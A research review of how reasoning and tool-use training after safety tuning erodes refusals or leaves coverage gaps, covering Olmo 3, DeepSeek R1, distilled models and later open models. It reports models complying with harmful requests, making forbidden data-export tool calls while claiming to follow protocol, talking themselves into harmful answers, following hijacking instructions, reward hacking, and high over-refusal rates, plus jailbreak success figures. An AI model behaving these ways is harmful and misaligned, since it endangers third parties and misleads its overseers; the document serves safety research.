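# Safety coverage of capabilities added by reasoning reinforcement learning after safety tuning

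## How can the order of training stages leave a new capability without safety training?

Developers build a large language model in stages, first training a neural network to predict text and then to answer requests. They also teach it to refuse or safely redirect harmful requests, which is called safety tuning. Newer recipes add stages that teach the model to write out long reasoning before it answers, or to operate software tools. These stages change the same network weights that the refusals depend on, and their training data often contains few or no harmful requests. The model can therefore end up with a skill that safety tuning didn't cover, or with weaker refusals than it had before.

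### From text prediction to tool use

Olmo 3 is a convenient model for following the training stages because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the data and a saved copy of the weights (a checkpoint) for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version with seven billion parameters was pretrained on roughly six trillion tokens, or word fragments, followed by shorter runs on mathematics, code and long documents. This produced a base model, which continues text and has had no safety tuning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39.0% of the base model's answers to harmful requests from a test set called SORRY-Bench were unsafe.

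Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. The reasoning branch, Olmo 3 Think, used about 2.27 million SFT examples, about 90,000 of them on safety. Preference tuning then uses pairs of responses to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Olmo 3 Think used 200,000 prompts for this stage, about 12,000 of them on safety. For every prompt, a strong model generated the preferred response and a weak model generated the rejected one, so a safety pair did not necessarily contrast a refusal with a harmful answer.

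After safety tuning, the model is trained to reason by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards. Ettinger and colleagues list about 105,000 prompts for this stage under mathematics, coding, precise instruction following and general chat, with no safety category.

Tool-use training teaches a model to write a structured call, with a function's name and arguments, that the surrounding software executes. A developer can do this by having the model imitate example calls, as in the non-reasoning branch of Olmo 3, or by rewarding the outcome. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does the latter for mathematical problems, rewarding the model when a rule-based check accepts its result.

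Training stages do not always run in a single sequence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) finds that the strong open models are trained by imitation first and reinforcement second, but frontier recipes repeat these stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, describes a recipe that goes through both kinds of training twice. A safety stage can therefore come before one round of reasoning training and after another. For each stage, it matters which checkpoint, or exact version of the model, the training starts from and whether that checkpoint already refused harmful requests.

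### Imitating reasoning and rewarding it

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Developers have two main ways of teaching this, which affect the model quite differently.

SFT adjusts the weights to make a given response to a request more probable. Formally, it minimises −log *p*(response | request), summed over the examples. If the responses contain chains of thought, the model learns to write them. A stronger model often wrote these chains of thought, in which case the procedure is called distillation. The student model learns the patterns in the examples, which include the mathematics and may well include the habit of attempting anything the user asks.

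Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named, gives the model no example answers to copy. The model writes its own attempts, and a program checks them by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. This program replaces the second network that earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback trained on human preferences to score responses. In the simplest version, which *DéjàQ* (2026) writes out, the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for any other, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

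Since RLVR reweights text that the model already produces some of the time, one would expect it to move the model less than imitation of somebody else's writing does. There is some evidence for that. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared small reasoning models with an ordinary chat model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much more probable a model's responses are under its own weights than under the other model's. On harmless ethics questions the divergence was 19 for a model trained by reinforcement learning, 27 for a distilled model and 410 for a model fine-tuned on reasoning traces. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text the gap was much narrower, at 346, 357 and 474. Each figure comes from one released model, so this is a comparison of three recipes more than of three methods. (Kini and colleagues count distillation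 and SFT on traces separately, though both are imitation.)

### What the reward leaves out

Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-R1 both build on an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question *q*, the model writes a group of *G* answers; DeepSeek-R1 used 16. The checker gives them rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. Each answer then gets an advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of its group:

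$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The group average does a job for which an older algorithm, PPO, needs an additional network, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts the memory this saves among GRPO's attractions. In simplified form, training maximises the following quantity, averaged over questions:

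$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \rho_i A_i \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, and ρ_i is the probability of answer *i* under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Increasing *J* makes answers with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The full version also limits how far ρ_i can move in one update and still increase *J*. The last term, the KL penalty, lowers *J* as the model moves away from a reference version of itself, π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

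In a mathematics run every *q* is a mathematics problem, so no update compares a refusal with a harmful answer. If a harmful request did get into the batch, the checker would find the correct number in neither the refusals nor the harmful answers and would give all of them zero. Every reward would then equal the group mean, and no answer would have an advantage over another. Ettinger and colleagues delete such groups before the update because they carry no gradient. Rewarding correct mathematics therefore doesn't train the model to start complying with harmful requests or to keep refusing them.

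Training on mathematics can still change refusals, because it updates weights that also shape responses to everything else. Only the KL penalty resists this, but the algorithm computes it on answers to the training questions, so in a mathematics run it measures drift only on mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 set the penalty's coefficient, β, at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, which let the reference drift too. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty "as a common practice", and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* leaves it out of tool-use training. The penalty also can't preserve refusals if the reference model never had them.

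A missing safety category in the reinforcement learning data is a reason to test a model, but it doesn't prove that the model has become less safe. Ettinger and colleagues report that the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think had a safety score of 65.8 after SFT, 67.7 after preference tuning and 70.7 after reinforcement learning. In the larger version, a longer run on the same reinforcement learning data raised the score from 68.8 to 83.6. The general chat prompts, which make up about a fifth of that data and use a language model to grade quality, may partly explain these gains. Some of them come from the Tülu 3 collection, which was also the source of Olmo's safety prompts.

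### Erosion and coverage gaps

Two different failures can come out of this sequence, and it is easy to run them together.

A chat model that declines to write a phishing email might comply with the same request after its developer trains it further on competition mathematics. This is erosion, the loss during a later training stage of refusals that the starting checkpoint had.

Suppose a chat model refuses in conversation to reveal the identities of patients in a drug trial. Its developer then connects it to the trial database and gives it search and export tools. Given the same request, the model calls the search tool and then the export tool. It has not lost its ability to refuse, since it still does so in conversation, but its safety tuning contained only refusals in prose and no examples of declining to make a tool call. This is a coverage gap, a situation that a new capability makes possible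 and that safety training did not include.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports a real case much like this example. A model answered a pharmaceutical request by citing its duty to follow data protection protocols while it called the query and export tools with forbidden settings. All six leading models in the study sometimes refused in text but made the forbidden call anyway. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave five open models access to tools and matched versions of harmful requests they had refused in chat. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of these versions led to an unsafe call.

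A model may still behave safely in a situation its safety training didn't cover, because refusals sometimes generalise. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a pilot that fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless examples. This data contained no tool calls, yet some of the models also made fewer harmful tool calls afterwards. Whether existing refusals extend to a new situation should be measured case by case.

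To show erosion, researchers must compare answers to the same request from checkpoints before and after the suspected stage. A coverage gap can be shown with a single checkpoint, by comparing its answers to the same request in two settings. A high rate of unsafe answers is not enough to show either. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant of Olmo 3 on mathematics directly from the base model, without safety tuning first. Latif and colleagues found that 35.1% of this variant's answers on SORRY-Bench were unsafe, compared with 39.0% of the base model's. On a second test set, AILuminate, the rates were 39.2% and 35.4%. The variant is plainly unsafe, but that is not evidence of erosion, because it had hardly any refusals to lose.

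Reasoning training can cause erosion and a coverage gap at the same time. It may weaken refusals in the final answer, and it also adds a chain of thought, where harmful content can appear and which safety tuning on short answers never covered. A developer facing erosion can try to recover behaviour that the starting checkpoint still shows, but closing a coverage gap requires writing new examples.

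### Where the idea comes from

Research from 2023 described both abilities that safety training never covered and the erosion of safety training by later tuning. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, argued that pretraining covers far more ground than safety training, so a model has abilities that its refusals do not cover, which they called mismatched generalisation. They expected scaling to make this worse, and concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they guard ("safety-capability parity"). In their account, the uncovered abilities came from pretraining, before safety tuning, but later post-training stages can also add abilities after it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found early evidence of erosion. They fine-tuned two chat models for one pass on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary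 instructions. The share of harmful requests whose responses received the worst harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes, forgetting of the earlier safety tuning and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, and did not decide between them. Mixing 500 safety examples into the GPT-3.5 Turbo run reduced the rate to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%.

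### How researchers measure refusals

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfilled, according to a judge. The name comes from work on jailbreaks, which add adversarial text to a request to get past refusals, but researchers also use it for requests without such text. "Unsafe rate" and "harmfulness rate" are similar measures.

The judge is almost always a program. Some judges search for stock refusal phrases, others are classifiers trained to spot harmful text, and others are general language models given a rubric. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s.

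Measured attack success rates depend heavily on the evaluator and the cutoff for success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) ran eight evaluators over the same 1,040 responses and got rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, while human labels put the rate between 4% and 5%. With a single five-point judge, the rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 counted as success and 1.3% when only the maximum did. Agreement among judges is little reassurance, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found kinds of request on which they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) objects to test sets whose "harmful" prompts are not really harmful, and warns that a judge that errs more often on one system than on another will bias any comparison of the two. This bias is a particular concern when comparing reasoning models with chat models, because their outputs look quite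 different.

A reasoning model's chain of thought may contain harmful help even when its final answer refuses, so Latif and colleagues judge the two separately. A model may also reach its output limit before it answers. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate requests, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7%, even though the model refused no more requests. Whether the unsafe rate rises or falls during training can also depend on the test set. Between SFT and the end of reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 Think's unsafe rate fell from 8.9% to 7.6% on SORRY-Bench but rose from 13.8% to 15.3% on AILuminate.

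A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so careful studies also report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. In the audit by Kini and colleagues, ordinary chat models refused 0.52% of harmless ethics questions, compared with 15.77% for models trained with GRPO-style reinforcement learning, 32.00% for distilled models and 82.73% for models fine-tuned on reasoning traces. Although the models fine-tuned on reasoning traces refused the most harmless questions, they scored more than twice as high for toxicity as the chat models, 41.93% against 17.72%.

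Researchers can often check tool calls without a judge. Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 fixed rules that check the name and arguments of each call, for instance whether it requests protected health data or omits a required approval. The rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model.

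## How unsafe were the early open reasoning models, and are their successors safer?

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Anyone could download its weights and read its chain of thought, and several groups tested its refusals within weeks. On most tests, R1 gave more harmful answers than DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek had released a month earlier. The gap varied widely, and on a few tests V3 did worse. Some open models released since then refuse direct harmful requests far more reliably, but jailbreaks still work on at least one of them almost every time.

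### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 and V3 both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained. DeepSeek turned this base model into V3 with SFT and reinforcement learning, and into R1 with a separate sequence of four training stages, which *DeepSeek-R1* describes. Because R1 does not descend from V3, a safety gap between the two is not a sign that reasoning training eroded V3's refusals.

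The first stage was a short round of SFT on what DeepSeek calls cold-start data. The company had already built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to V3-Base with no SFT. R1-Zero solved problems well, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make the reasoning readable, DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct solutions, had human annotators and V3 rewrite them in a conversational style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand of the results.

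In the second stage, DeepSeek trained this model by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a rule could check. An extra reward encouraged it to keep its chain of thought in one language, but no part of the reward concerned harm.

In the third stage, DeepSeek used the model from the second stage to write solutions to a large set of reasoning problems and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers, translation and similar tasks, some of them from V3's own SFT data. It then fine-tuned the original V3-Base on all 800,000 examples. R1 was therefore trained on text from the second-stage model but has none of that model's weight changes. DeepSeek's breakdown of the examples has no safety category. It lists about 395,000 on mathematics, 211,000 on code and 178,000 "general" ones, with the rest on science and logic. The examples from V3 may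 have included refusals, but DeepSeek gives no count.

DeepSeek added safety rewards only in the fourth stage, a second round of reinforcement learning that lasted 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300 steps, it used reasoning problems and rule-based rewards. For the last 400, it added general prompts and used two trained reward models to score the responses, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It had trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". This model scores each response individually, including its chain of thought and final answer. The reinforcement learning prompts included 12,000 about harmlessness and about 80,000 on mathematics, code, science and logic.

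DeepSeek kept the last part of R1's training short because longer training on preference-based rewards risked reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without giving better answers. The case it documents involved the helpfulness reward model, so a flaw in how helpfulness was measured may also have shortened R1's safety training.

V3-Base had no safety tuning, so R1 started with little safety behavior to lose. Its safety gap with V3 therefore suggests thin safety coverage in R1's own training more than erosion. Some erosion could still have happened during that training, because R1 might have learned refusals from V3's examples in the third stage and then lost some of them over the next 1,300 steps of reasoning problems. DeepSeek published scores for the intermediate checkpoints on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and instruction following, but not on safety, so its results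 can't show whether this happened.

### DeepSeek's own tests

DeepSeek's hosted service has a filter that flags risky conversations by keyword, uses V3 to review them against a set of safety standards, and can then retract the response. People who download the weights get R1 without this filter, so *DeepSeek-R1* reports results with and without it. Only the results without it are evidence of what R1 learned in training.

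| DeepSeek's test | R1 alone | V3 alone | R1 with filter | V3 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, direct questions | 25.2% | 17.6% | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Unsafe answers, jailbreak prompts | 85.9% | 36.4% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| HarmBench safety score, chain of thought included | 35.0 | – | 89.3 | – |
| HarmBench safety score, final answer only | 58.0 | 67.0 | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Safety score across 50 languages | 74.2 | 75.3 | 85.9 | 86.5 |

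(In the first two rows a lower figure is better, and in the last three a higher one.)

DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 direct questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 across both languages. GPT-4o then judged whether each response was safe, unsafe or a bare refusal. R1 and V3 did about equally badly on discrimination, with 19.7% and 20.3% of answers unsafe. R1's worse overall result came mostly from illegal activity (28.9% against 17.3%) and from harm to people, which includes self-harm, threats and breaches of privacy (32.5% against 17.5%). R1 also did somewhat worse overall than OpenAI's GPT-4o, a popular chat model of the time, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the same questions with whatever filters OpenAI applies to it.

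When DeepSeek combined its questions with prompts from a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates, R1's unsafe rate rose by 60.7 percentage points, compared with 18.8 for V3 and 8.4 for GPT-4o. R1's refusal rate fell from 5.6% to 1.9% with the jailbreaks, while every other model in the comparison refused more often, though V3 only slightly.

Of the six standard benchmarks DeepSeek used, R1 did much worse than V3 only on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. On the other five, the two models were within about two points of each other. R1's HarmBench score was 23 points lower when the judge also saw its chain of thought, so R1 must quite often have written harmful material in its reasoning and left it out of the final answer. This is surprising, because the safety reward model had scored the reasoning too. V3 writes no separate chain of thought, so it is fairer to compare only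 the final answers, which scored 58.0 for R1 and 67.0 for V3. DeepSeek reported only one version of its in-house results, so it is unclear how much of the 85.9% came from the reasoning.

DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score to copyright. R1 tended to comply with requests for the lyrics of well-known songs, which HarmBench counts as unsafe. If that were the whole explanation, the score would matter little to anyone worried about weapons or cybercrime.

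The strongest evidence in R1's favour comes from DeepSeek's test in 50 languages. DeepSeek translated its questions to make a set of 9,330, and gave 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. R1 finished 1.1 points behind V3 and one point behind GPT-4o. Applying the same scoring to the Chinese and English results gives about 74 for R1 and 81 for V3. V3's lead shrinks from about seven points to one when the other languages are included, almost entirely because V3's score falls. Perhaps V3's safety tuning worked best in Chinese and English and carried over poorly to other languages, in which case its advantage over R1 depended on language coverage. DeepSeek translated only a sample of the questions into the less common languages, so this is only a plausible reading.

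### Outside comparisons of R1 with V3

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) incidentally tested the copyright explanation in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. They gave both models 200 HarmBench requests from six categories, none of which was copyright, and had the classifier Llama Guard judge the responses. It flagged 30.0% of R1's responses as harmful and 18.0% of V3's, a gap that copyright can't explain.

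The percentages work out to 60 harmful responses for R1 and 36 for V3. Half of the 24 extra responses were about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, where R1 gave 13 harmful responses to 28 requests and V3 gave one. The models did equally well on harassment, and both did badly on cybercrime and misinformation. Twenty-eight requests are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a difference is most worrying in this category. Attack success rates also don't distinguish vague harmful answers from workable ones, and DeepSeek warns that R1's stronger reasoning can make a dangerous plan more feasible.

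Marjanović and colleagues tested two much smaller chat models on the same requests. Google's Gemma-2-9B gave one harmful response out of 200, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave 27. V3, which did not have R1's kind of reasoning training, did worse than both. Some of R1's poor record may therefore come from DeepSeek's general approach to safety rather than from R1's long chain of thought.

In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test and found a larger gap. They wrote 3,100 test cases from a Chinese government standard for generative AI and ran them in Chinese and English. R1's attack success rate was higher than V3's in all four categories that they scored, by 31 points on average. Most of the gap came from English, where the rates averaged about 62% for R1 and 13% for V3 across the four categories. In Chinese, they averaged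 about 22% and 9%.

The category "violation of core socialist values" covers subversion, separatism, terrorism and ethnic hatred, and readers outside China might not consider all of these unsafe. But R1's English rates were even higher for commercial misconduct (69.0%) and infringement of people's rights (66.1%), so political content doesn't explain the result. Ying and colleagues attribute it to the visible chain of thought, but they report no scores with the chain of thought hidden, so this explanation is a guess.

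Under jailbreaks, the order of the two models reversed in the study by Ying and colleagues. V3's rates were mostly between 95% and 100%, while R1's were typically 80% to 90% in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English. Marjanović and colleagues found the two close together under attack, at 72.5% for R1 and 66.0% for V3, and both of the small chat models did slightly worse than R1. DeepSeek's own jailbreak test had put R1 almost 50 points behind V3. The ranking evidently depends on which jailbreaks the testers choose. R1 fell to jailbreaks most of the time in all three studies, but not always more often than V3.

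Results for direct requests are more consistent, with R1 doing worse than V3 in all three studies, by 8, 12 and 31 points. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) is the one clear exception. Its researchers, who work at the telecoms company China Unicom, used a Chinese benchmark with two parts. The first uses multiple-choice questions to test whether the model recognises risky content, and R1 got 71.41% right, compared with 84.17% for V3. The second asks risky questions that the model should decline, and R1 did better on these. It refused 67.60% of them, compared with 59.83% for V3, and gave no harmful answers, compared with 0.43% for V3.

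R1 was therefore worse than V3 at recognising risk in multiple-choice questions but better at refusing risky requests in conversation, so multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of refusal behaviour. The result is also hard to reconcile with that of Ying and colleagues, whose benchmark follows the same government standard and also covers discrimination and political values in Chinese, but ranks the two models in the opposite order. It seems best to treat the difference between R1 and V3 as unsettled in Chinese but real in English.

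### The tests that made headlines

The best-known figure about R1's safety, an attack success rate of 100%, comes from a small test that used only jailbreak attacks. Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania applied an automated jailbreaking method to 50 random prompts from HarmBench, and all 50 attacks succeeded. Fortune (2025) reported the result two days after its publication on 31 January 2025, and the figure soon circulated without its context. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, cite it as R1's rate on "harmful prompts" and don't mention the jailbreaks. Without jailbreaks, more than half of R1's final answers to HarmBench requests were safe, both in DeepSeek's test and in that of Marjanović and colleagues.

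Cisco ran the same attack on other models. SecurityWeek reported that it succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% of the time against the rest. The 96% was for Meta's Llama 3.1, according to Futurism. Cisco's data can't really distinguish R1 from Llama 3.1, because with 50 prompts, the difference between 96% and R1's 100% is two prompts, and a 95% confidence interval around 50 out of 50 extends down to about 93%.

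In this test, training a model to reason was neither necessary nor sufficient for a bad result. Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, did about as badly as DeepSeek's model, while o1, which is a reasoning model, did best. This matters for Cisco's explanation that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms".

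The other early comparison that drew attention, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025), tested DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. The researchers generated 1,260 unsafe prompts, spread evenly over 14 kinds of harm and a range of writing styles. They used GPT-3.5 to judge the responses, then checked by hand those it marked as unsafe or uncertain. They confirmed 151 unsafe responses from DeepSeek's model (12.0%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%).

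Reading this as a tenfold difference between R1 and o3-mini has two problems. The first is that OpenAI's interface rejected 565 of the prompts as policy violations, apparently before o3-mini had processed them. Arrieta and colleagues counted these as safe, and acknowledge that they were in effect testing OpenAI's whole system. Without those prompts, o3-mini's rate is 15 out of 695, or 2.2%, which is still far below R1's 12%. But the filter had probably removed the most blatant prompts, so the two rates no longer come from the same test.

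The second difficulty is that the DeepSeek model was the distilled version with 70 billion parameters, not R1 itself. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning a Llama model on R1's 800,000 SFT examples. DeepSeek gave its distilled models no reinforcement learning, so the 70B version never went through the 400 steps in which R1 received rewards for safety. The 12% figure therefore applies to R1's distillation onto Llama and can't be used as a result for the full R1.

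Zhang, Lei and colleagues then tested all six distilled models on the same two-part benchmark in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). They compared each with the chat version of the model it came from, although DeepSeek had started five of the six from versions without chat tuning. Accuracy at recognising risky content was lower in four distilled models, by up to 9.8 points, and higher in two. Accuracy on discrimination was lower in all six. But the share of harmful answers to risky questions was also lower in four of the six. In the other two it was 1.30% and 0.86%, compared with zero for the chat versions.

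The 70B model is the exception, because DeepSeek started it from the chat version, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so comparing the two shows the effect of distillation. Recognition of risky content fell from 87.43% to 82.58%, while refusals of risky questions rose slightly, from 52.48% to 55.08%, and harmful answers halved, from 6.91% to 3.46%. On this benchmark, distilling R1 into a safety-tuned model did not erode its refusals. The benchmark is in Chinese, where Llama's original safety tuning may have been weak, so one shouldn't expect the same result in English.

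### Later open models

Nobody appears to have run the same test on both R1 and the open models of 2026, so there is no measured trend from one generation to the next. The available evidence comes from separate evaluations, several of them by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

In September 2025 CAISI tested R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1 against four American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but it still responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions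 meant to divert them from the user's task. The announcement is openly partisan, and in it the Commerce Secretary declares that American AI dominates, but the 86-point gap doesn't depend on that framing. The results are consistent with the early tests and show that DeepSeek's updates during 2025 had done little to prevent jailbreaks.

DeepSeek's next major model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was much better than its predecessor at blocking direct harmful requests but hardly better at resisting jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), an evaluation by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that the model blocked 100% of direct harmful requests, while jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

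GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by another Chinese developer, Z.ai, did better under attack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judges it probably the most capable open model at its release. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Jailbreaks often made its responses less detailed. None of the public agent-hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on it either. Attacks that an automated system tailored to the model were more successful, and the American models held out longer against tailored attacks.

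GLM-5.2 was weaker on biology, where it answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models in the evaluation but much more often than the American ones. As in the comparison of R1 with o3-mini, the American models had their developers' filters switched on and GLM-5.2 had none, because someone running the downloaded weights would have none. People with the weights can also remove a model's refusals altogether, so CAISI treats GLM-5.2's answer rates as a lower bound on how easily it could be misused.

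The cyber tests provide the most telling evidence on coverage. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 written requests for help with cyberattacks. CAISI then gave it ten agent tasks, which involved using tools over as many as 300 turns to develop working exploits for software vulnerabilities, and it refused none of them. The difference could be a coverage gap that appears when the model has tools, or it could come from how the tasks were framed. The written requests stated a malicious purpose but the agent tasks did not, and developing exploits is also part of ordinary security research. CAISI attributes the compliance to the missing malicious framing. Giving the model the same openly malicious request with and without tools would tell the two explanations apart.

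## Is the loss caused by learning to reason, or by how the models were compared?

The safety gap between R1 and V3 doesn't show whether learning to reason caused the loss, because DeepSeek trained the two models separately. A better controlled experiment from 2026 found that training on written-out reasoning makes models comply with more harmful requests, but those models had never had safety tuning. The evidence that reasoning training erodes safety tuning is weaker. Two studies compare R1's distilled models with their supposed originals, but in nine of the ten pairings DeepSeek started from a different model.

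### What a fair test needs

A test for erosion has to include the exact checkpoint where reasoning training began. A model with the same name and size is not enough, because developers often release both base and chat versions, and the two can differ greatly in what they refuse.

That checkpoint and the trained model must also answer the same requests under the same system prompt, and the same judge must score their answers with the same cutoff. The choice of test can reverse a result, as it did when Zhang and colleagues compared R1 with V3 in Chinese.

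Comparing a model's refusals before and after training can show that the training changed them, but not that the reasoning was responsible. Qi and colleagues weakened refusals by fine-tuning on ordinary instructions without long reasoning. A fair test therefore needs a control in which a second copy of the starting checkpoint is trained on the same problems and final solutions, with the chains of thought deleted.

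Let *A*₀ be the attack success rate of the starting checkpoint, *A*_c that of the control and *A*_r that of the model trained on reasoning. The total change then splits into two parts:

$$A_r - A_0 = (A_c - A_0) + (A_r - A_c)$$

The first part is the effect of fine-tuning on the content, and the second is the effect of adding the chains of thought.

### The same problems with and without reasoning

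Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of controlled test in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They had the reasoning model Qwen3-32B solve 20,480 mathematics problems and kept only the solutions whose final answer a program had confirmed. Each solution consisted of a long chain of thought followed by a step-by-step summary and the answer. For the control data, they deleted the chain of thought. They then fine-tuned separate copies of three base models, two Qwen3 models and InternLM2.5-20B, on each version of the data for eight passes.

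The safety test was HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests in ten categories. GPT-4.1 scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Attack success rose substantially on all three models after training with chains of thought, and much less after training without them. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Ren and colleagues give the figures in full:

| Qwen3-14B-Base | Attack success rate | Self-rationalising responses | Score on MATH500 |
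|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0% | 6.3% | 77.8% |
| Trained without chains of thought | 23.3% | 31.0% | 82.4% |
| Trained with chains of thought | 53.7% | 67.3% | 95.1% |

Of the 33.7-point rise, 3.3 points came from the mathematical content and 30.4 from the chains of thought. The 3.3 points amount to ten requests out of 300 and could easily be chance. The 30.4 points are far too many to be chance, although they were measured with one response per request.

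The control, a model trained without chains of thought, is good evidence that reasoning training made the model more willing to give harmful answers, and not just competent enough for those answers to score a 5. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, the control improved from 0.53 to 2.11, while the model trained with chains of thought reached only 1.42. Yet the control's attack success rate barely changed. Ren and colleagues also report that the base models often gave short, direct refusals.

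After training on chains of thought, the model typically began with a warning, then generated reasoning that justified answering, for example that the request was "for educational purposes". It then gave harmful details surrounded by caveats. The researchers call this self-rationalisation, and it resembles what others have named self-jailbreaking. They measured it with a program that flags a response when its reasoning contains more than two phrases from a fixed list, which covers educational or hypothetical framing, legal and ethical caveats, and signs of accepting the user's goal.

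Across checkpoints from training with chains of thought, the rate of self-rationalisation rose with the attack success rate (a correlation of 0.98). In the control run, the correlation was weak (−0.25). Self-rationalising phrases also became five times as common in the control without much increase in harmful answers, so the phrases can't be sufficient to cause compliance. The program may also flag long responses more often just because they have room for more phrases. Ren and colleagues call the correlations descriptive and don't take them to establish a mechanism inside the model.

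They attribute the safety loss to the "procedural patterns" in the chains of thought, such as backtracking and trying alternatives. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the two datasets differ in more than those patterns. Examples with a chain of thought are much longer, so the model trained on them processed many more words in the same number of updates. At test time, this model also reasons before it answers, while the control doesn't. The extra harmful answers could come from a lasting change in what the model will do, or from reasoning about a harmful request. Making this model answer the same 300 requests without a chain of thought would help separate these two explanations.

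Ren and colleagues also trained models on chains of thought from Countdown, a simple arithmetic game that involves plenty of trial and error but little mathematical knowledge. If those models had also become less safe, it would have strengthened the case that procedural patterns cause the loss of safety, but the safety analysis covers only the two mathematics datasets.

The experiment is the strongest evidence so far that chains of thought can by themselves make a model less safe. It doesn't measure how much safety tuning erodes, because Ren and colleagues deliberately chose base models to avoid the complications of earlier alignment training. The models had presumably learned the refusals they lost from pretraining text. Refusals learned in a dedicated safety stage might be more robust, or there might just be more of them to lose. Repeating the experiment with the same two datasets on the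 chat versions of these models would be the obvious test.

The experiment is also about imitation. Ren and colleagues trained the same 14B model with GRPO on the same problems, but they report only its capability scores, so their results don't show how reinforcement learning affects refusals.

### An audit of three training routes

Most other studies compare models that others had already trained. The audit by Kini and colleagues is among the broadest, with 15 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It compares five instruction-tuned chat models with models made by SFT on reasoning traces, by reinforcement learning and by distillation. It covers safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethical judgement, privacy, and questions about events after the model's training data ends.

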